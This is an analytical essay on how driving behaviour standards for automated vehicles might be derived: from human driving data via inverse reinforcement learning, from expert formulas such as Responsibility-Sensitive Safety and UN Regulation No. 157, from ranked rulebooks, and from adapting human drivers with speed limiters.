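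Sadigh and colleagues thought automated vehicles were defensive and hard to read because most planners had treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid. Their car merged in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down. It blocked two lanes to get someone to move into a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A user study suggested that the car could get people to respond as it had planned.

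Two years later, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had the car estimate a driver's weights during the encounter. The car could choose actions to reveal the driver's style or level of attention, which worked significantly better than only watching. This also avoids the stop-sign problem, because the car creates the varied situations it needs to tell one explanation from another. However, the car is experimenting on drivers who haven't agreed to take part, which a regulator might want to limit.

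An article in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes this way of driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. It doesn't imitate human driving, since few people reverse at a junction to let someone else go first. The recordings help the car predict how a driver will respond to being blocked, but a regulator can't determine from them whether blocking the driver is acceptable.

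### Can a car learn which human actions are errors?

Papadimitriou and colleagues cite Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia's 2019 paper for the suggestion that a computer copying human driving can recognise people's mistakes and leave them out. If it can, copying human driving would be much easier to defend.

The 2019 paper doesn't show this. It does estimate an "error distribution", and one of its figures has the caption "Learning Human's Error Distribution", so the misreading is understandable. But the paper defines the error as

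Δ(τ) = R_learned(τ) − R_true(τ)

R_learned is the reward function that the automated vehicle has inferred for a human driver, and R_true is the one the driver actually follows. The error is therefore the vehicle's mistake about the driver. Sadigh and colleagues attribute it to causes such as too little data, a missing feature, or differences between drivers. The error would be zero for a person who drives terribly but exactly as the model predicts.

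To estimate the error in a learned reward, researchers asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories. If the learned reward scores the first trajectory 0.3 higher than the second but the person prefers the second, the learned reward must be wrong about the difference by more than 0.3. After 100 such comparisons, they set a bound of 0.1 on the error for any one trajectory, at what they describe as a confidence level of 0.74.

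The bound on the learned reward's error was used to test whether the automated vehicle stayed safe when its model of other drivers was slightly wrong. If the learned reward can be wrong by up to 0.1 for any path, a driver might take any path whose learned reward is within 0.2 of the best one. A program searched those paths for the one that was worst for the automated vehicle. In a simulated lane change, a collision became possible only once the error reached 0.11, so the vehicle passed. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 was enough, and it failed. The test is useful for checking a vehicle that predicts other people's driving, but it doesn't remove bad habits from the vehicle's own driving.

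Inverse reinforcement learning removes some human errors without anyone having to label them as mistakes. Suppose 90% of drivers brake in good time for a queue and 10% brake late because they are looking at something else. The fitted model scores braking in good time higher than braking late by ln 9, or about 2.2. A car that picks the highest-scoring path will then brake in good time on every approach.

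This works best for random slips that are rare or cancel out. Slips in following distance may be frequent, and they may not cancel out because distraction is more likely to let a gap shrink than widen. If drivers keep a 2-second headway 90% of the time and a 1-second headway the other 10%, the average is 1.9 seconds. If headway is one of the features, the update rule will adjust the weights until the model's expected average is also 1.9 seconds, which makes the slips part of the inferred preference.

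Shared bad habits are a bigger problem. If 80% of drivers roll through a stop sign, a vehicle that always chooses the highest-scoring path will roll through it every time. The method relies only on how often drivers do something, so the 20% who stop appear to be the ones making a mistake.

### What people do and what they prefer

The paired comparisons suggest a better way to find errors, by checking people's driving against their stated preferences. Someone who rolls through a stop sign but, when shown both trajectories, prefers the full stop has given some evidence that the rolling was a lapse. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may differ from what drives their behaviour on the road, but treat the answers as a reasonable approximation. Anyone trying to separate errors from preferences, however, would be looking for that difference.

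In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard proposed that users show a car the style they want by driving it themselves. The researchers fitted a reward function to data from real drivers and could reproduce different styles. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive the way they do.

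Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, including merging onto an expressway and turning at lights. The students later rode through some of the same tasks in four automated cars. One car reproduced the student's own driving, another copied a different participant, the third was deliberately aggressive, and the fourth was deliberately defensive. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that students wouldn't recognise their own drive. The students tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, though the style they identified as theirs correlated little with how they had driven.

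The participants were few and young, and they faced no danger in a simulator, so the size of the difference may not hold on real roads. If its direction does hold, a car that learned perfectly from its owner's driving would follow other cars more closely than the owner wants as a passenger. In that case, even unlimited demonstrations would give the car the wrong weights.

Researchers can learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations, or use both. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a computer design each pair of trajectories so that a person's choice between them would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In a driving task, this found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't select comparisons this way. In the stop sign example, the computer would ask about a junction with a hedge, where the candidate weights favour different trajectories,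 instead of asking more about the original junction.

Comparisons still measure the preferences of the person answering. A passenger may prefer a car that rolls through an empty junction, while a pedestrian about to step off the kerb may not. If most drivers roll through and say they are happy to, a computer cannot identify this as an error from either their driving or their answers. The standard for judging it has to come from outside the data, for example from traffic law or from trained judges who rate the driving.

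## The case for standards written by experts

People who favour expert-written standards would ask what a driver ought to do at a stop sign, and would treat the share of drivers who roll through as evidence of bad habits. Experts would publish their rules and numbers so that anyone can inspect and dispute them. Their standards can also cover dangers that rarely appear in recordings. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive on motorways, where pedestrians are rare, yet it requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across at up to 5 km/h.

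Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, doubt that a vehicle could work out the right behaviour from examples. Crashes are so rare that no set of recordings could include every kind. A vehicle that copied good driving would not learn the principles behind it, so it could not apply them in a new situation. It also couldn't explain its decisions, which matters when an injured person has to prove negligence. Inverse reinforcement learning partly solves the problem with principles, because it infers trade-offs that can carry over to new junctions, but nobody can read those trade-offs in a network like DriveIRL's.

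Regulators can also apply expert standards without waiting for crash statistics. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours. At 30 mph, an automated vehicle would have to drive about 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. They add that changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2017, because Waymo's driverless cars have long passed 30 million miles. But they are still far from 30 billion, and a regulator who has to approve a new vehicle before it carries passengers has no mileage to judge it by.

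### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. As an alternative to counting miles, they proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They wanted to define precisely the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they might harm others. The formulas are based on five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

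The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the front car brakes hard without warning. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't touch:

gap = v_rear × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_rear + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_rear) − v_front² ÷ (2 × b_front)

- v_rear and v_front are the speeds of the two cars.
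- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_rear is the least it will brake by afterwards.
- b_front is the most the front car is assumed to brake by.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the next gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

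Suppose one car is following another, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time. If the rear car then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. If it brakes at no less than 8 m/s², its braking distance falls from 120.1 to 60.1 metres, and the minimum safe gap falls to about 19 metres.

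| Assumptions, with both cars at 30 m/s | Required gap | Time headway |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 10 instead of 8 | 90 m | 3.0 s |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car stops instantly | 135 m | 4.5 s |

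The experts' choice of parameters determines the standard. The Michigan drivers in Huang and colleagues' study kept an average headway of 1.42 seconds on highways, which is about 43 metres at this speed. The formula gives the same gap if the rear car brakes at about 5.7 m/s². The same formula can therefore justify a gap much longer than the average driver's, equal to it, or less than half of it.

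Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the car in front can brake harder covers more emergencies but makes for very defensive driving. In the extreme case, every car ahead is treated as standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robot drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

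Still, a formula is easier to argue about than a percentile. Anyone who objects to a 19-metre gap can ask whether this car, with these tyres, can really brake at 8 m/s² on this road. If it can't in the rain, the figure is wrong in the rain. (The 17-metre cut-in distance from the Michigan data would fail even this permissive version of the formula if both cars were doing 30 metres per second.)

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too short, for instance because someone has cut in. The car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_rear* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that verifies each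 step of a proof, to check that no collisions occur for motion along the lane.

The need for a proof influenced the rules. An RSS car calculates its response to each nearby vehicle separately, then applies the tightest limit. RSS leaves out a rule that cars should speed up a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. Such a rule might sometimes prevent a crash, but it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the proof would no longer work.

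The proof's guarantee is also limited. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, so the aim is that an automated vehicle should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes. In mixed traffic many won't follow the rules, and someone has to decide which of their mistakes are reasonable.

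### The simulated drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, it came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, the systems may drive at up to 130 km/h.

Some of its rules are simple thresholds. UNECE, the UN body that publishes the regulation, sets a minimum time headway for cars that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, a gap of 26.7 metres. With the parameters used above, RSS would require about 30 metres at 60 km/h if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and 11 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². Above 60 km/h, the regulation defers to national law on following distance.

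Emergencies are harder to cover with a table. The regulation forbids a system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, the experts who wrote it used reference driver models, which are simulated human drivers. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated vehicle should too. The original 2021 wording, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, applied this to conditions not covered by specific rules, and set the minimum at what "a competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risks.

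The January 2023 version offers two such drivers as guidance for when another vehicle cuts in, leaves the lane to reveal an obstacle, or brakes suddenly ahead. The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2.

The emergency braker does nothing until it detects a danger, then brakes as hard as it can. In a cut-in, its response begins when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

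The anticipating driver brakes earlier and more gently. It first checks whether the other car is moving towards its lane and would reach it before the automated vehicle had passed. If so, it calculates two gaps with formulas similar to the one in RSS. The longer gap assumes comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and the shorter one assumes maximum braking of 6 m/s², and both assume that the other car could brake at 7 m/s². The driver doesn't brake while the actual gap is greater than the longer one. As the actual gap shrinks towards the shorter one, its braking rises to 4 m/s². A further check, based on how fast the cars are closing, can raise that to 6 m/s². The driver's reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

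In this example, both drivers face the same cut-in. The automated vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Nine metres ahead, in the next lane, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) starts to drift into the automated vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second.

| | Emergency braker | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to respond | 0.375 s after the drift begins | At once |
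| Brakes come on | After 1.53 s | After 0.75 s |
| Gap left by then | 1.4 m | 5.3 m |
| Braking | Building towards 7.6 m/s² | Building to between 4 and 6 m/s² |
| Result | Hits the car at a closing speed of about 4.5 m/s | Stays more than a metre clear |
| Classification | Unpreventable | Preventable |

The crash is preventable under one expert model but not under the other, even though the first model assumes weaker braking. Almost all of the difference comes from when the modelled drivers start to respond.

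The main text of the regulation has a stricter rule for some cut-ins. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision, measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, is more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The drift must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The rule in effect assumes a driver who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses this as a standalone driver model. Few people react that fast, so the rule in effect sets a standard for machines.

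In the example, the threshold is 5 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or 0.77 seconds. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8, the tyre reaches the reference point after 1.15 seconds. At that moment, the time to collision for a vehicle that hasn't slowed is 0.65 seconds. This is below the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply and the choice between the two simulated drivers matters. If the car had started 10 metres ahead, the time to collision would have been 0.85 seconds and the system would have had to avoid the crash, even though the emergency braker would still have hit the other car. UNECE expected such cases and noted in the regulation that a system may be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

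In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), the European Commission researchers who designed the anticipating driver explain why they did so. They object that in the regulation's original models and in RSS, the driver either does nothing or brakes in an emergency, whereas a defensive driver slows down gently to avoid emergencies. They compared four models and found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable crashes. They also judged their own model the most suitable on real traffic data, but others need to check that result because the researchers were assessing their own design.

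### Rules in order of rank

Sometimes a vehicle can keep a safe distance only by crossing a solid line. Experts can settle conflicts like this by ranking the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a company that developed automated vehicles.

Each rule in a rulebook assigns a path a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could multiply the seconds spent over the limit by the greatest excess speed, so a car that drives at 55 km/h for 3 seconds scores 30. Scores are needed because the car may have to break a rule for a more important reason, and should then break it as little as possible. For a collision with a person, the score could be the energy transferred to the body.

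The experts then rank the rules. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that the other path breaks more badly. If the ranking covers every pair of rules, the car compares paths on the top rule first and moves to the next only if they tie.

When penalties are added up, as Gerdes and Thornton did, a long enough delay can outweigh crossing a line, but in a ranking no delay can do so if lane keeping ranks above progress. A car programmed to rank lane keeping directly above progress could therefore wait behind a broken-down van all day. Censi and colleagues deal with this by adding a rule against getting blocked and ranking it above lane keeping. They also let experts give two rules the same rank and combine their scores with weights when nobody is prepared to say that one should always take priority.

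Regulators don't have to rank every pair of rules. A car passing a parked vehicle will cross the lane boundary to leave more room if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and will stay in its lane and pass closer if the order is reversed. A regulator that accepts either behaviour can let each manufacturer choose the order.

Other rankings involve serious moral choices. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it was bound to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down and the impact would be gentler. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above those that were not,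 it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might prefer the second ranking, while the people in the vehicles might prefer the first.

Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, written after an informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving that choice to engineers. They would let manufacturers decide the rest, and would use recordings of local driving to learn some lower-ranked details, such as the usual clearance from an obstacle. The safety rules would still rank highest, so bad habits in the recordings couldn't override them.

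Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including odd ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in around a dozen ranked groups. Ranking that many would be a lot of work, but a committee could do it.

One ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 rules into seven groups for people to rank, because the rules themselves can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. The basic ranking agreed with human preferences in about 81% of comparisons between paths, but the best order changed with the situation. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The basic ranking favoured swerving away from them, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians were the ones who had approached it. Chang and colleagues suggest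 that predictable driving should rank higher in dense traffic, and that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When the rule on staying on the correct side of the road was changed to check only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons. Measuring clearance by the closest approach, or by adding up every moment the car was too close, also changed it in a few.

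A published ranking of driving rules could have helped with only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Putting "don't pass a stopped school bus" above "don't block priority vehicles" would have exposed the conflict that made stopped cars move on. The ranking would not have helped in Austin, where the remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the bus.

### Goal functions set by governments

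Rules for human drivers rely on discretion. British drivers must show "reasonable consideration" for others, and police rarely prosecute someone who drifts slightly over the speed limit. Automated vehicles record their speed and position continuously, so every small breach leaves evidence. Reed and colleagues ask whether prosecutors would then have to act on every breach. They consider exceeding the speed limit and driving onto the pavement as two cases in which breaking a rule might be safer. They argue that existing traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles and that new ones wouldn't be enough, because nobody can foresee every situation in which an exception makes sense.

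One proposal is to use "ethical goal functions", which score possible outcomes. The vehicle looks for the action with the best score, but specific rules still apply where they are adequate. Government bodies would define the functions with input from citizens and others affected. The functions could differ between regions and change over time, and manufacturers could still give their cars a distinctive driving style within them.

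A goal function may look just like the reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, but a public body chooses its weights and has to defend them. In the earlier stop-sign example, a government could simply decide how many seconds of delay a unit of risk is worth. Rolling through saves 3 seconds and adds one unit of risk, so a government that wanted cars to stop would have to value that unit at more than 3 seconds. The same weights would then apply at every other junction. Few politicians would want to state how much of other people's time justifies a given risk to a pedestrian. Having to state this number makes the proposal hard to adopt, but it is also a good reason to adopt it, because any vehicle that trades time against risk uses such a number, published or not.

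### Asking experts about a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that the crashes in Regulation No. 157 are ethically straightforward, because everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids them. They wanted to know what experts would say about situations where people's interests conflict.

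They interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video of an automated vehicle coming up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting and will be on time only if the car keeps its speed. The car may not legally cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no legal place to overtake is in sight.

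The reasons the experts gave in their interviews fell into 13 categories, ranging from moral principles to the details of controlling the car. When asked about the cyclist, they consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues conclude that an automated vehicle should put safety first but may depart from a rule when following it strictly would undermine important values and departing from it is well justified.

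That conclusion doesn't fit easily into a ranking. If obeying the double line ranks above making progress, the car stays behind the cyclist for as long as the line lasts. If progress ranks higher, the car crosses whenever that saves even a second and no higher rule forbids it. The experts seem to want something in between, which needs either a weight or a list of exceptions. A standard also needs numbers for how far ahead the opposite lane must be clear and how much room the cyclist should get, and these can't be derived from "safety first".

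The choice of experts matters, just as the choice of drivers matters for standards based on recordings. Suryana and colleagues recruited experts through their own professional contacts and then through recommendations, and 17 of the 18 were in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. This is a reasonable way to collect the reasons people might give, but it can't show how widely people share them. Experts in a country with different cycling habits might also answer differently.

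### Scoring paths one at a time

Experts who struggle to write a general rule may still recognise good driving when they see it. Waymo has used this kind of judgement to build a public dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as a scooter rider falling over, animals on the road and people directing traffic around construction. The dataset partly answers the objection that recordings miss rare dangers, although it can only include dangers that someone has already met.

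For each segment, trained raters find the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. A computer model proposes up to 64 paths for the next 5 seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters choose three to score, at least one of which must be good driving. Every path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

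These deductions amount to a small behaviour standard, and some of the values are odd. A path with one safety problem scores 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and hesitates. A rulebook would not treat those as equal. Raters may use their discretion to correct some cases, but a written standard is supposed to replace that discretion.

Xu and colleagues grade an automated driving system by comparing its planned path with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. At 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, a plan gets a rated path's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. Outside these limits, the score drops quickly. For example, a plan 5 metres ahead of a perfect path at 3 seconds gets 5.6 instead of 10. The limits are tighter at lower speeds. The plan keeps its best score against the three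 paths at each time, and the final score is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

The raters' scores capture something that imitation misses. Across 19 systems, closeness to the path the vehicle had driven was only mildly related to the raters' score. One system was among the best at matching the recorded path, but the raters scored it well below most of the others. There is often more than one good way through a difficult situation, and measuring distance from a single recording penalises the others. Developers can also train directly on the raters' judgements, as the makers of the Poutine system did. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* (October 2026) still used the score as a benchmark.

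But the score is too coarse to be a safety standard. A plan that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets 4, and so does one that follows a path the raters gave 2. The 1-metre sideways tolerance is a bigger problem. If the raters gave full marks to a path that leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of room, a plan that leaves half a metre can also get full marks.

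## The case for making human driving more like automated driving

Standards usually apply only to automated vehicles, whether they come from recordings or from experts. Nyholm and Smids (2018), in *Automated cars meet human drivers*, argue that human drivers should also adapt. For instance, if most drivers roll through a stop sign, a government could try to get them to stop instead of asking whether automated vehicles should roll through it too.

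### How automated vehicles and human drivers misread each other

Engineers design automated vehicles to optimise safety, fuel use and travel time. These vehicles brake gently, wait longer behind cyclists before overtaking and follow traffic rules strictly. Human drivers settle for driving well enough, which may include speeding, braking hard or following too closely.

These different styles make it hard for automated vehicles and human drivers to predict each other. An automated vehicle can measure how nearby cars move, but Nyholm and Smids thought engineers didn't yet know which measurements distinguish safe human driving from unsafe. Human drivers learned what to expect from other humans, so the driver behind an automated vehicle may expect it to start rolling when it is still waiting. People would need a separate set of expectations for each kind of vehicle, which is a heavy mental load.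 They also can't clear up a misunderstanding with an automated vehicle by waving or making eye contact, as they do with other drivers.

Nyholm and Smids conclude that clashing driving styles and unreliable expectations make crashes more likely. They had little evidence for this. Automated vehicles had just under 20 crashes in 2015, mostly when human drivers rear-ended slow-moving ones. They also warn that human overseers might have prevented other crashes, and that companies were testing in fairly safe places such as Mountain View, California.

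Nyholm and Smids's picture of automated vehicles as strict rule-followers is also out of date. Waymo's cars now drive more like people than some competitors' cars have, and some have illegally passed school buses. The argument still applies wherever human and automated driving differ, and the example they use most is speed.

### Who should adapt to whom

They describe three ways to reduce the mismatch. Engineers can make automated driving more human, designers can keep a person involved in some decisions, and governments can make human driving more like automated driving.

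Most of the debate had been about making automated vehicles drive more like humans. One consultant to a Dutch government programme proposed "naughty software", which would break rules in situations where many people do. Nyholm and Smids object that neither automated vehicles nor human drivers should adapt to the other's immoral or illegal habits. Speeding raises the risk to other people above the level that democratic governments have agreed to accept, so automated vehicles shouldn't copy it. People who want them to copy it usually reply that a car keeping to the limit in faster traffic is dangerous. Nyholm and Smids answer that slowing the rest of the traffic down would also remove the danger.

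Their principle rules out some bad standards but leaves many questions open. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can justify a short or a long following gap, depending on the braking figures experts choose. If the law permits both gaps, the principle gives no basis for choosing between them unless somebody has already judged one immoral.

Keeping a person involved may work better for exceptions to traffic rules. Nyholm and Smids imagine a large branch lying in an automated vehicle's lane on an otherwise empty road, with a double line that it may not legally cross. Software may struggle to judge whether crossing is acceptable, but the adult inside would find it easy. That person could make the decision without taking over all the driving, just as pilots can switch off some autopilot features and leave others on. Nyholm and Smids agree with other philosophers that it would be unfair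 to make people take over just before a crash, because they can't react quickly enough. Any task given to a human must be one the average person can do.

Waymo's remote assistants have a similar role. In Austin, one of them gave the wrong answer to a simple question about a school bus.

### Speed limiters, alcohol interlocks and collision warnings

Nyholm and Smids suggest three devices for making human driving more like automated driving. Their main example is the speed limiter. If human drivers couldn't speed, an automated vehicle would no longer need to speed to merge with them. It would also have less varied behaviour to predict, and both the vehicle and the human driver would have more time to correct a wrong guess. A car 100 metres away arrives in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h but in 5.1 seconds at 70 km/h, so an automated vehicle that pulls out in front of a speeding driver gives that driver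 about two seconds less to respond.

An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol. If every car had one, drivers would be more consistently alert, though some would still be tired or looking at their phones. Forward collision warnings alert drivers who are about to hit something, which gives them some of the risk detection that automated vehicles have.

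At the stop sign, a collision warning could help a driver who expected the car in front to keep rolling. But none of the three devices would make that driver stop at the line, and changing the junction itself might be more effective.

Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks had existed for years by 2018, but few drivers had adopted them. Nyholm and Smids suspected that a bias towards the status quo was the reason, and expected automated vehicles to make people reconsider.

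### Freedom and dignity

A Canadian truck driver challenged an order to use a speed limiter in court, arguing that it violated his fundamental freedoms. He won at first, but another court overturned the decision. Nyholm and Smids argue that drivers have no legal freedom to speed and no moral freedom to expose others to greatly increased risks, so a limiter takes away only the physical ability to speed. Safer traffic could also give elderly and disabled people more freedom if it allowed more of them to travel by car.

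This reply is convincing as long as the device has the correct limit. If it applies a 25 mph limit on a 50 mph road, it prevents the driver from driving at a legal speed.

The objection from dignity is that people should be able to apply the law to themselves, and a driver who can't speed no longer chooses to obey the limit. The legal theorists Henry Hart, Albert Sacks and Jeremy Waldron associate this capacity with human dignity. Nyholm and Smids doubt that dignity requires a choice about every rule, whatever the consequences. Drivers with a limiter still have many other traffic rules to apply, and laws that protect people's lives support their dignity too. This defence works well for one device but would weaken if governments kept adding more, because each would leave drivers with fewer rules to apply.

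A reviewer of Nyholm and Smids's article suggested a voluntary contract under which people could drive manually only if they agreed to use a speed limiter. Nyholm and Smids point out that some drivers would refuse, so a government would still have to decide whether those drivers have any right to speed.

### Does a safer alternative create a duty?

Nyholm and Smids also argue that if automated driving proves much safer than human driving, people who drive themselves will have a duty either to switch or to take extra precautions. Their argument relies on the idea that exposing others to a risk can be acceptable if you take due precautions. A safer way to travel raises the level of precaution that others can reasonably expect.

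Nyholm and Smids assumed that automated vehicles would be safer, partly because legal scholars had argued that such vehicles wouldn't be legally viable otherwise. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes now supports that assumption where its cars operate. But people elsewhere can't switch to its robotaxis, and many people who live where they operate can't afford to take one for every trip or to buy a new car with similar technology. Nyholm and Smids say that people can't have a duty to take over in a crash if they are unable to. By the same reasoning, people who have no access to automated driving can't have a duty to switch to it.

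Those people could still take precautions. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) report in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* that fitting speed assistance takes hours of work and costs hundreds of dollars per vehicle. That is a lot more for someone with an old car than for a city government, but a driver who can't afford the device can still keep to the speed limit. Almost everyone can therefore afford to meet the moral duty to take precautions, while a legal duty to install a limiter might require a subsidy.

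It is less clear that automated vehicles create the duty. A speeding driver was just as dangerous to pedestrians before automated vehicles existed. Nyholm and Smids could reply that automated vehicles make the danger easier to avoid, but this is true only for people who can easily switch to one. The best reasons for fitting a speed limiter are that speeding harms people and the device is cheap, and neither depends on automated vehicles.

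*Need for speed?* makes a case of that kind. It argues that, with few exceptions, the law should require every vehicle to have a limiter that makes speeding impossible. It relies on the principle that a state should regulate a product's design if four conditions hold:

- The regulation would greatly reduce the harm that illegal use of the product does to others, without causing comparable harm.
- That use ought to be illegal.
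- The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
- No other feasible method would work better.

The condition about comparable harm is open to challenge, because a driver halfway through overtaking may need extra speed to get back in lane. The article accepts that limiters add some risk of this kind but considers it small compared with the lives they would save, and cites simulator research in which drivers with limiters overtook less. It answers the objection about cost by arguing that people too poor to own a car already bear the risks of other people's speeding, and that governments could subsidise the devices with the money saved on hospitals and emergency services.

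### Meaningful human control

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that all three of Nyholm and Smids's strategies sacrifice too much. If automated vehicles copy human rule-breaking, their designers in effect legalise what elected legislators have prohibited. If vehicles hand difficult decisions back to people, the handover can be dangerous, and manufacturers may blame users for failing at tasks that almost nobody could do.

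Adapting people to automated vehicles is especially hard to justify for pedestrians and cyclists, whom Nyholm and Smids mostly left out. For example, pedestrians could wear a device that buzzes when they are at risk, but they would have to give up some privacy and freedom because of vehicles they hadn't chosen.

Mecacci and colleagues propose designing traffic for meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant people's reasons, such as their plans and values. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it well enough and accept moral responsibility for what it does. That person could be an engineer or a regulator who is nowhere near the vehicle.

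Their example is a zebra crossing. They rank the people involved in four levels, from lowest to highest: pedestrians and cyclists, vehicle users, vehicle designers, and the road authority. The system follows the wishes of the lowest level that respects the levels above it. When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, vehicles stop, even if a driver wants to keep going. If a pedestrian stays on the crossing just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the vehicle's user, who can honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian or let the vehicle decide. The road authority's rules never allow the vehicle to hit the pedestrian.

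The scheme requires a vehicle to judge whether someone standing on a crossing is a troublemaker or is lost or unwell, which may be very hard. Mecacci and colleagues leave this for further research and suggest that clever street design could reduce the need for such judgements. They would also allow some speeding where it endangers few people, for the sake of drivers' freedom, whereas Nyholm and Smids would not treat speeding as a freedom worth protecting.

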